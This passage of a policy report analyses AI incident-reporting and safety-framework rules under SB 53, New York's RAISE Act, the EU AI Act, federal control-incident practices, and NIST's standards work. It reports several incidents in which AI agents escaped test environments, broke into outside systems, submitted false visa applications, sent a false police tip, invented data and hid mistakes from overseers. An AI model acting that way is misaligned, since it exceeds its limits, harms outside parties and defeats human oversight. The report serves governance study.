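The dispute was about how to interpret a sentence that OpenAI itself had written. SB 53 excuses a false statement made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no similar exception for failing to follow a framework. If a court found that the sentence required the safeguards, OpenAI's sincere belief that it didn't would not be a defense under the statute's text, though it could reduce the penalty. The Midas Project could compare the release with the promise only because OpenAI had published both its framework and its account of the model.

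### Whether self-written rules are worth enforcing

The main objection to these laws is that companies write their own tests. SB 53's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". Its operative sections make reporting mandatory, but they don't require it to be standardized or objective. Each developer chooses its own capability thresholds, evaluations and safeguards, so readers can't easily compare two frameworks. A California State Assembly committee analysis described the bill as taking "a very light-touch approach".

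Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that "mere transparency is insufficient", but acknowledges that the law holds developers legally accountable to their own commitments. The law's defenders rely on that accountability. Before 2026, a company could abandon a voluntary safety policy with little legal risk unless it had misled consumers or investors. Now California's attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking its framework or lying about its compliance.

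Making companies' safety promises enforceable is a real change, but it rewards vague promises. Suppose one company commits to withholding any model that scores above 60% on a named biological weapons test until two specified safeguards are working, and another commits to "appropriate safeguards for capable models". A prosecutor can use a test score to prove that the first company broke its promise, but would need experts to argue about what "appropriate" means to win against the second. Company lawyers will notice this difference, and an Illinois auditor would have the same difficulty judging whether the second company had kept its promise.

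A company can also weaken a precise promise before keeping it becomes inconvenient. The 30-day rule at least requires the company to explain the change publicly, so employees, customers and legislators can object. This public explanation may matter more than a fine to a company that cares about its reputation.

The objection is therefore stronger than the reply on the quality of the safeguards. The state laws can help catch a company that breaks a clear promise, but they do little to make it promise more. New York's law improves on this modestly by requiring detail. The EU Code does more, because it requires state-of-the-art methods and gives the AI Office enough information to dispute a company's claim that its risks are acceptable. However, signing the Code is optional, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the act.

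### Reporting on AI that builds AI

Developers increasingly use their own models to write code, run experiments and design new models. This could speed up progress and leave fewer people checking the work, so regulators have reason to ask how much of the research the models do.

The EU Code has the most direct requirement: the Model Report must outline how the company intends to develop the model further over the next six months, "including through the use of other AI models", and how future versions may differ in capability. This gives the AI Office some warning, but a high-level description need not include figures such as the share of experiments that AI agents run or how often a person reviews the agents' code.

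The state laws cover AI research agents only as a source of internal-use risk. A company that found its research agents evading oversight in a way that could cause a catastrophe would have to include that assessment in its quarterly summary. If the agents behaved well but tripled the speed of its research, the company would have nothing to report, because the statutory definition of catastrophic risk does not include faster progress alone. New York's AI office could try to fill this gap through its power to consider additional reporting requirements. SB 53 gives Cal OES no comparable power, so California would need a new statute.

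## Reporting incidents

Unlike safety frameworks and risk summaries, which are due on a schedule, incident reports are due only when something goes wrong. An incident rule must specify what counts as an incident, when the reporting period starts and who must be told. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that policymakers should tie reporting rules to the public purposes they serve. If the purpose is to stop an attack in progress, reports must reach someone who can act within hours. Reports meant to show which safeguards fail can come weeks later, but they have to cover small events as well as disasters.

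NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes reporting from information sharing. Reporting is a formal notice to a designated government body about a qualifying event. Sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Other developers will hear of an event outside the legal definition only if the company decides to share it.

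### The state laws

California's SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

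Only the deception clause covers an event that has not yet hurt anyone. It is limited to cases where the model deceives its own developer and the increased risk is of a mass-casualty or billion-dollar catastrophe.

A frontier developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can also report incidents to Cal OES. SB 53 does not require a developer to notify people or organizations harmed by its model.

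New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's definition but shortens the deadline to 72 hours. Governor Hochul's office said that period runs from when a company determines that an incident occurred. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 also started the period once the developer learned enough facts to reasonably believe an incident had occurred. The trigger can matter more than the number of hours, because if only a final determination starts the 72 hours, a company can investigate for a month first. Illinois's SB 315 sends reports to the state's emergency management agency, apparently on New York's 72-hour schedule.

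### The EU's serious incidents

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. The reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death, serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

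The voluntary Code of Practice replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines:

| Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach related to the model, including cyberattacks and theft of its weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

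The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Companies have longer to report a death than a breach, probably because a breach or a power failure can still be spreading while officials wait for the report.

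The Code also adds cybersecurity breaches, which the act's definition does not mention. This addition matters for the intrusions of 2026, but it applies only to companies that signed the Code. Meta refused to sign in 2025, so it would have to report a break-in by one of its models only if the break-in caused one of the harms listed in the act.

### The federal practices for "control incidents"

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which includes a definition of an incident that does not depend on harm. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, adds that the agencies were especially concerned with unreleased models and those with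 reduced safeguards.

An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits an operator set to define the task or preserve human oversight, even if they affect no outside party. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If an agent follows instructions that an attacker hid in a web page, the agencies do not treat the result as primarily a control incident. They also distinguish control incidents, which have an AI system as their source, from cybersecurity incidents, which have a computer system or information as their target. An agent that breaks into a company's network causes both, while one that makes an unauthorized payment may cause only a control incident.

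The agencies define a "near-miss" as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. None of the state laws has such a category.

When the NSA (2026) announced the practices on October 20, it described control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. The full definition in the document is broader. It would cover an agent that switched off its own monitoring inside the lab, which a company relying on the announcement could fail to report.

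The last three practices advise companies to coordinate with affected parties (practice 8), notify the government (practice 9) and share information publicly (practice 10). According to Hoefer, the document provides channels for reporting incidents and near-misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA, and calls for a root-cause analysis and an after-action report from companies. It also advises companies to give outsiders a way to report problems to them. But it leaves severity scores partly to future work and has each organization set its own criteria in the meantime, so two companies could disagree about whether the same action was "significant".

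### What developers disclosed in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI learned of the breach from Hugging Face, probably less than three weeks after it happened, since OpenAI dated the tests to July, according to EconoTimes, and had acknowledged the breach by July 21. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) puts the gap at several weeks. OpenAI notified EU authorities. California officials said the breach did not meet their state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance think tank.

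Anthropic disclosed four similar cases between July 30 and September 9. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. That finding matters under SB 53 because, without an injury or a catastrophe, these events could qualify as reportable only under the clause on deceiving the developer.

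Google and Meta also acknowledged that their models had left test environments and hacked real organizations, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). Companies often disclosed such events weeks or months late. Independent researchers found some of them first, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026).

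Anthropic's October 9 disclosure included the 20 visa applications and a false tip that a model had sent to the Philadelphia police during testing. Police criticized the delay of about two months in detecting and reporting the tip. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip.

| Event | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | When the affected party learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
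| Hugging Face breach | July | When Hugging Face told OpenAI | Before OpenAI did |
| False police tip | July | Late September | Early October |
| Visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | October 8 |

A deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened the longest gap in the table, from the first visa application in May to late September. Cutting California's deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would have saved at most 12 days, while better monitoring could have saved months. According to Johnson, METR's president told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests, because people cannot read that much data.

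Companies have also started their own reporting schemes. On September 16, OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misalignment and disclosed six further incidents from the previous six months, all involving systems still in development. Wheatley reports that agents had invented data, moved files onto the public internet without permission and hidden mistakes from the people overseeing them. The hidden mistakes come closest to SB 53's deception clause, but OpenAI would have to report them to California only if they revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

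A developer can change or abandon its own reporting scheme, and outsiders cannot tell what it left out. In September, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders that AI companies had "not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". They asked for binding standards because companies decide how much to disclose when transparency is voluntary.

State incident-reporting duties also apply to developers but not to the firms that test models for them. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, describes an October test in which agents run by Trajectory Labs, an evaluation firm, repeatedly visited the live website of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute. Both organizations published accounts in November, though no regulator required it. Epoch proposed that evaluators get consent before such tests, monitor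 them actively and report fully afterwards. Neely concedes that both had reputational reasons to be open, so the example is weak evidence of what a company with more to lose would do.

### The visa applications under each definition

The visa model switched to the State Department's real form after the practice copy failed to load. The department processed none of the applications and said the model had not compromised its systems.

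| Rule | Did it require a report? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | No injury or catastrophe, and no known deception of Anthropic |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | No | Similar definition; neither law had taken effect |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | No | None of the listed harms |
| EU Code of Practice | No | None of those harms and no serious cybersecurity breach |
| October 9 White House demand | Apparently | "Incident" undefined; legal force doubtful |
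| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | No, but they advise one | Fits the definition of a control incident; voluntary |

Among the state laws' clauses, the one on loss of control comes closest to covering the incident. Anthropic had confined the model to a practice form, and the model acted outside that limit, which fits the ordinary meaning of losing control. But the clause also requires death or bodily injury. The deception clause does not apply either, because although the model submitted false applications to a government website, nothing Anthropic or the department has disclosed suggests it was trying to deceive Anthropic.

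The federal definition fits much better. Nobody told the model to use the live website, and using it broke the limit that defined its task. The agencies list unauthorized interactions with external parties as an example of a control incident. A company could argue that the forms were not "significant" because they were incomplete and nobody processed them, but this is a weak argument when the model made 20 submissions to a government department. If an engineer had stopped the model after it opened the live form but before it submitted anything, the event would probably have been a near-miss.

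Anthropic told the State Department about the applications at least eight days after discovering them. If the definitions in state law had covered the event and the deadlines had run from discovery, a report on that date would have missed New York's 72-hour deadline but probably met California's 15-day one.

### Why rules based on harm miss warnings

Nobody has reported an injury from the false police tip, so SB 53 did not require a report. If officers had acted on the tip and hurt someone, the incident could have become a reportable loss of control, even though the model's behavior and the failure of Anthropic's safeguards would have been the same.

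Deaths and billion-dollar losses are also too rare to reveal much about which safeguards work. By the time an agency had enough reports to see a pattern, the harm would already be severe. Hoefer argues that near-misses can show "what nearly fails repeatedly", and that a collection of reports can separate behavior that only looks alarming from behavior that tends to progress toward harm. GovAI recommends that mandatory regimes cover near-misses, along with incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, which the EU does not require even when a company reports one.

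The New York legislature's original 2025 bill had come closer to this. It covered a model acting without a user's request and critical failures of a developer's controls, but only if the event provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A company could have argued that the visa forms showed no such risk. The Hugging Face breach would have been much harder to exclude because it showed that models could escape containment and attack a real company. The final law adopted California's approach instead.

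Defenders of harm-based rules can argue that an injury is easier to identify than an increase in risk, and that a company should not be fined for misjudging an ambiguous event. Cal OES may also get warnings from the quarterly summaries of internal-use risk, though these may not describe a particular escape.

### How broad a definition should be

Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, compares defining an incident to a company deciding what counts as a cyberattack. If the definition is too narrow, the security team misses attacks. If it is too broad, the team wastes time on false alarms. If it is too complicated, attackers gain time while staff decide whether an event qualifies.

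*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that each developer write a "national security case" before releasing a system, explaining why the system is safe enough. An incident would be "any event which weakens a claim" in the case, and the developer would have 24 hours to notify the government. If a developer had claimed that its agents could not act on outside websites without permission, it would have to report an agent that submitted even one visa form without permission. This definition would cover warning signs without needing a list of harms, but it depends on claims the developer writes. A vague case would lead to few reportable incidents, and a case written just before release might not cover a model still in testing.

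Any broad rule risks bringing in more reports than an agency can handle. Johnson writes that many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or thousands of escapes may have occurred over the summer of 2026. A thousand escapes over three months would mean about 11 reports a day, not counting near-misses. An office with a handful of technical staff could not investigate each one, and an urgent report could sit unread among minor ones.

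Under-reporting is currently the larger problem. The public knows of a few dozen cases at most. GovAI notes that the public learned of them from companies, victims, researchers and government evaluators, although several jurisdictions already had reporting duties. Over-reporting is easier to manage because a recipient can sort or sample reports it does not have time to read in full.

A broad definition can also be paired with deadlines that vary by incident, as in the Code. A legislature could require notice within a day or two when a model has entered someone else's system, a fuller account within weeks, and a monthly list of near-misses in a standard form. The visa applications would then have needed a prompt report, while an agent's single attempt to open a blocked website would have gone on the monthly list. The law would also have to set a minimum standard for monitoring, because companies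 could otherwise have fewer incidents to report by monitoring less closely.

### Protecting companies that report

Companies that want to report incidents candidly still have to worry that their reports will be used as evidence against them. Constantin reports that the SI Force discussed at its November 12 meeting how operators of critical infrastructure could report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. According to EconoTimes, the members did not adopt a rule or create a legal protection.

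*White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software company Emergent, describes advice to federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. The item gets the date of the meeting wrong, so it is weak evidence for the details. The general claim has some support from Newsroom America, which on November 23 listed a CSIS update on the task force's "recommendations on cyberattack liability".

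The choice of which companies receive liability protection matters a great deal, because a bank that reports an attack is normally the victim, while a developer whose agent attacked the bank may be responsible for the damage. Waiving the developer's liability would benefit the company whose safeguards failed.

Even by Emergent's account, the task force was only advising federal regulators. It cannot stop California's attorney general from suing, or a company like Hugging Face from seeking damages. Congress can provide wider protection, and in 2015 did so for businesses that share certain information about cyber threats. That law expires on December 11, 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to extend its protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups want cyber threat-sharing law renewed through defense authorization bill*). The law could help a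 developer share the details of an intrusion, but it fits the visa case poorly because the model filled in a public form and did not attack the website.

The argument against protecting companies from liability when they report incidents is that liability gives them a reason to prevent incidents. *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, makes a similar argument against a separate Senate bill that would limit technology firms' liability and states' power to enforce the law against them. EPIC considers the bill dangerous at a time when AI is speeding up the discovery of software flaws. The concern applies at least as strongly to AI developers. If filing a report removed the penalty for a careless test, a company could spend less on containment and file the report afterwards.

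Congress has shown how to address companies' fear of being punished for candor while leaving them responsible for the damage. Under its 2022 law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure companies, nobody can sue a company merely for submitting a required report, and the report cannot be used as evidence in court. A victim can still sue over the incident and prove the case from logs, emails and testimony.

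In US aviation, pilots can report their own mistakes to a system that NASA runs, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the penalty if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident. GovAI has proposed testing safe harbors for early, candid reports, and these safe harbors could use similar conditions. A developer would not qualify if it had ignored known gaps in its containment or if its model had caused serious harm.

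The aviation rule also has a useful deadline. A pilot must report within ten days of the violation, or of when the pilot became aware "or should have been aware" of it. Under the same wording, an AI company would lose protection if it took months to notice its model's actions because it had not checked the logs.

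## How agencies write the standards

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to assess catastrophic risks, and the EU AI Act requires developers to evaluate their most powerful models. None of these laws specifies how to run an adequate test. Until there is a standard, a company can comply with a weak test, and the agency that receives the result can't tell how much it means. In the United States, writing the standards is mainly the job of NIST and its AI center, now called CAISI. In the EU, it is the job of the AI Office and the European standards bodies.

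### What makes a test adequate

A company can test whether its model gives novices significant help with biological weapons by running an "uplift" study, which compares people who can use the model with people who have only the internet, on a harmless task that needs similar skills. If 3 of 10 people succeed without the model and 5 of 10 succeed with it, the study proves little, because a gap at least that large would appear in about half of such studies even if the model made no difference. If each group had 100 people and the success rates were still 30% and 50%, a gap that large would appear by chance in fewer than 1 in 100 studies. A company that wanted a reassuring result could therefore run a small study and truthfully report that it found no significant effect.

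A testing standard can prevent this by setting the size of the groups, the time and tools they get, and the scoring method. It can also require testers to read what the model wrote. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, notes that evaluators may have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to learn whether it failed because a question was flawed.

Federal guidance on these points is still incomplete. NIST is taking comments on *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, a draft about uplift studies, until February 22, 2027. An earlier NIST draft covers automated benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that a computer can score. According to Executive Gov, a news site on federal agencies, NIST warns in that draft that benchmarks work best on tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time. They are less suitable for tasks that involve people or keep changing,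 and many of the dangers that reporting laws cover are of that kind.

The states mostly leave testing methods to developers. SB 53 requires a company's safety framework to describe how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices, but doesn't specify which ones to adopt. Illinois relies on auditing standards that accountants wrote without AI models in mind. New York's AI office has the most discretion, because it can make rules on what companies report and could ask for details such as sample sizes.

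### What the 2023 order asked of NIST

President Biden's order gave NIST 270 days, until July 26, 2024, to produce the guidance and testing resources listed in section 4.1.

| Task | What NIST delivered |
|---|---|
| Guide to managing the risks of generative AI | Final version on July 26, 2024 |
| Guide to secure software development for generative AI and dual-use models | Final version on July 26, 2024 |
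| Initiative on guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities | New evaluation programs in spring 2024 |
| Guidelines for red-teaming, especially of dual-use models | Draft on managing misuse risk on July 26, 2024; second draft in January 2025 |
| Testing environments | Dioptra, free software for testing models against attacks, on July 26, 2024 |

NIST did this work with little money. In January 2024, Axios (2024) quoted one critic who called $10 million "inadequate" and another who blamed Congress and the White House for neglecting the agency for years.

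NIST finished the general guides on time but not the misuse guidance. The misuse guidance mattered most for reporting because developers were supposed to base their red-team tests on it. It was still a draft when President Trump revoked the order, so the government never had a settled method for comparing different companies' results.

The finished guides remained available after the revocation. They had always been voluntary, so their legal status did not depend on the order. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its main framework for AI risk. The center has since published work on the statistics of evaluations and on monitoring models after release, but NIST's publications list doesn't include a final version of the misuse guidance.

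### From safety institute to CAISSI

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in NIST. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It appears in October 2026 documents as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Its mission changed along with its name. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed the center's focus areas as spreading AI through the economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, and securing American systems. Its current mission statement, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still includes testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but it also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology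 by foreign governments. The center is thus supposed to judge American models impartially while defending their makers against foreign regulators.

The center can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, and the institute tested models from both companies with its British counterpart later that year. CSIS reports that by mid-2026 the center had also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These agreements give government testers early access to many of the leading American models, but no power to delay a release. A developer that dislikes the center's findings could become less willing to cooperate.

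Outsiders have had more trouble learning what the tests found. In June 2026, Republican Senator Ted Budd responded to reports that officials had told the center to stop publishing its evaluations. In a letter included in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he argued that published results help other researchers and had warned businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In November, the Associated Press reported that the center had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

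That description is too broad, because the center has kept publishing guidance, along with results on Chinese models. NIST's list includes the October incident practices, the draft on uplift studies, and assessments of two models that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June and August. Businesses can find much less public government assessment of the latest American models.

The center has also lacked stable leadership. ABC News reports that the department hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official said Fall's appointment was temporary from the start, and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In November, NIST's director was still running the center as well as NIST. Two former officials told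 the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear this will let politics influence the center's findings, while others hope it will bring the center more attention and money.

Congress gave the center $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP puts the center's working budget at about $15 million, because the center also had a $10 million loan from a government technology fund to spend over two years. The British institute has about eight times the center's annual appropriation.

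IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people, with nothing left for computing or contractors. IFP thinks the center needs $84 million a year to do everything the AI Action Plan assigns it. Developing evaluations and standards would take $24.6 million of that, which is more than the center's whole 2026 budget. The administration has asked for $27 million for fiscal 2027, which is close to IFP's estimate for a minimal version of the center.

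Low pay is a further problem. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the top of federal pay scales at around $250,000, a fraction of what companies offer even middling AI specialists. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that the center should recruit experts for "tours of duty". Short postings would bring in current knowledge, but experts who expect to return to a developer may hesitate to write rules the developer would dislike.

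### How the EU wrote its Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Few such protocols existed when the act passed in 2024. Formal standards for these models would take years, so the act directed the AI Office to organize a Code of Practice to use in the meantime.

Drafting began on September 30, 2024, with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments. The AI Office appointed independent experts to lead four working groups. These experts wrote the drafts and revised them after each round of comments, without the AI Office asking participants to vote on a text. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The final version was due by May 2, 2025 but came out on July 10, just 23 days before the duties began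 to apply.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained that model developers had their own workshops with the experts while other participants had far less access. Many companies objected that the drafts went beyond the act. The experts needed developers to share their technical knowledge and sign the Code, so developers had influence even without a vote.

More than two dozen companies had signed by early August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Most leading Western developers accepted a detailed text within weeks of its publication. They had a legal reason to sign, since it gave them a ready way to show compliance.

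### The late European standards

The EU used a slower method for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The AI Act sets broad requirements for accuracy, human oversight and risk management, and leaves the technical detail to "harmonised standards". Once the Commission has listed a standard in the EU's official journal, regulators presume that a product that follows it meets the requirements the standard covers.

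In May 2023, the Commission asked two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025. Their members are national standards organizations, and most of the experts who draft the texts work for companies or other interested groups. The experts have to reach broad agreement, publish a draft for comment, answer objections and put the text to a vote. This process is slow even for products such as toys or lifts. For AI, the experts also had to turn duties about fundamental rights into technical instructions, which standards bodies had little experience of doing.

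The two bodies missed the deadline, and the full set of standards was still unfinished in mid-2026. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply on August 2, 2026. Companies would have had to prove compliance without the standards meant to show them how, and many asked the EU to delay the duties.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed starting the duties once standards and other support were ready, with two final dates as the latest possible start. The amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline, uses fixed dates instead. Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit now begin on December 2, 2027, a delay of 16 months. Duties for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, begin on August 2, 2028, a year later than planned.

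The postponement didn't change the duties for frontier models, which rely on the Code. It does show that the people who write a standard can affect when a law takes effect, since legislators granted more time after CEN and CENELEC missed their deadline. The dates are now fixed, so companies will have to comply even if the standards are late again, unless legislators grant another extension.

### How well agencies have carried out AI orders

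In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) made the first systematic check of whether US agencies do what AI laws require. They split two executive orders, from 2019 and 2020, and the AI in Government Act of 2020 into 45 separate requirements. In October and November 2022, they searched public documents for evidence that agencies had met each one.

The researchers could confirm that agencies had implemented 27% of the requirements. Agencies had missed the deadline for another 16%, and the researchers could not determine the status of the remaining 58%. Some agencies may have acted without publishing anything, so the large unknown share is evidence of poor transparency more than of inaction. But agencies had met none of the four requirements with deadlines in the 2020 act, so a statutory duty did not guarantee that they would carry it out.

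Two of the requirements applied to many agencies. The 2019 order told agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for using those powers on AI. Only five of the 41 that Lawrence and colleagues examined had done so. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section of its plan, while the health department identified 11 relevant statutes in its plan. The 2020 order told agencies to publish inventories of their own AI uses, but 76% of 220 agencies and sub-agencies had no published uses.

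Lawrence and colleagues blame a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leadership, as well as vague instructions. The White House budget office issued its guidance on the regulatory plans about 16 months late and didn't say which agencies had to write one. The researchers asked a member of the responsible committee for a list and never got an answer.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found similar problems in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Ten of 23 major agencies had met all their AI requirements, 12 had met some, and one was exempt. Of the 20 agencies that reported AI uses, 15 had gaps or errors in their inventories. GAO recommended that the White House science office publish the missing list of agencies. The science office disagreed, and the recommendation was still open in July 2024.

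Results under Biden's 2023 order look much better, though GAO examined only 13 of its more than 100 requirements. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reported that agencies had fully implemented all 13. GAO chose requirements that were due early and had clear deliverables. Two required officials only to consider something. GAO also counted as fully implemented a framework that was due by the end of March and came out on June 27.

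*Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) offers a fairer comparison, because Ho worked on both studies and both check compliance with a similar duty. By October 2024, 30 of 35 large agencies (86%) had published either a plan for complying with new rules on their own use of AI or a statement that they used no AI, compared with 12% for the 2019 order. This time the budget office had explained more clearly what it wanted, and the White House paid closer attention.

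The plans often lacked detail. Of the 42 agencies that filed full plans, nine explained how they would implement safeguards for generative AI. Of the chief AI officers agencies had publicly named, 89% already held another senior post, and 65% of agencies had not specifically asked Congress for AI funding. Agencies had become much better at producing required documents on time, but that doesn't show they had the staff to do what those documents described.

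Later audits suggest that the workload has grown. GAO counted 94 government-wide AI requirements in force in July 2025 and ten bodies that oversaw or advised on them. In April 2026, GAO found that agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, although their use of AI had more than doubled between 2023 and 2024 (Lyskawa, 2026, *GAO Says Agencies Should Reflect On AI Procurements*).

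These studies mostly concern how agencies manage their own AI, so they are only indirect evidence about regulating developers. But the Bureau of Industry and Security followed a similar pattern under the 2023 order. It sent out its survey on time and never finished its reporting rule. Agencies tend to do well on a specific early task that the White House is watching, and worse on long technical work that depends on staff and money, such as writing a good testing standard.

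### Voluntary, classified and binding standards

| Form | Example | Speed | Legitimacy | Risk of industry capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | NIST guidance | Usually months | Public drafts and comments, but companies may ignore the result | High when the agency depends on companies for access and expertise |
| Classified | The cyber benchmark in the June 2026 order | Potentially weeks | Outsiders cannot check the method or the results | Hard for outsiders to detect |
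| Binding by reference in law | EU harmonised standards | Usually years | Legislators give the standard legal effect, but private bodies write it | High, because companies supply many of the experts and have more at stake |

Voluntary standards suit a field where the right method is still changing. NIST can publish a draft, learn from the people who use it and correct mistakes without a new law. Companies also share more with an agency that cannot punish them. Voluntary guidance can also become a condition of doing business. For example, the center has agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI systems before the government buys them. But NIST describes its work on standards for AI agents as "industry-led", and companies have little reason to push each other to adopt expensive tests. GovCIO Media's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards* describes another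 NIST report, which found that AI standards often lack clear measures of whether they work.

Some tests have to be secret. A realistic test of whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon needs questions and answers that would themselves help a weapon builder, and the government alone holds much of that knowledge. The America First Policy Institute argues on similar grounds that only the federal government can fully assess AI for national security. The June 2026 order gave the work on cyber capabilities to the NSA, CISA and the Treasury, and NIST has only a consulting role. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* reports that OpenAI and others wanted a civilian agency to run the evaluations.

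Classifying the standards doesn't solve the staffing problem. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says that CISA has lost a third of its staff and that the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead on AI risks beyond banking. It also cites media reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, delayed the order until officials shortened the testing period. If a well-connected investor can change a published order, similar pressure on a classified standard would be even harder to see.

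A standard that the law refers to is the only one of the three that a company can't ignore. It gives careful companies a clear target and stops careless ones from saving money on weak tests. It can also be challenged in court. In 2024, the EU's highest court ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public must have free access to the toy safety standards at issue, which the standards bodies had been selling. Giving a standard legal force also causes delay, and a method that takes three years to agree on may be out of date when it arrives.

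Reporting mandates should probably require a few basic facts and leave the rest flexible. A law or rule could require every developer to state how many people or attempts a test involved, what tools the model had, who ran the test and which safeguards were switched off. Developers can supply these facts whatever testing method they use, and an agency could use them to spot a weak test. NIST could keep revising its advice on methods, and the government could classify dangerous test questions while publishing how it scores the answers.

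Under SB 53, California could make voluntary federal guidance enforceable in the state without a vote in Congress or the state legislature, though only for incident reports. The law lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated document can then meet California's incident reporting duty by doing so.

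## What agencies do with the reports

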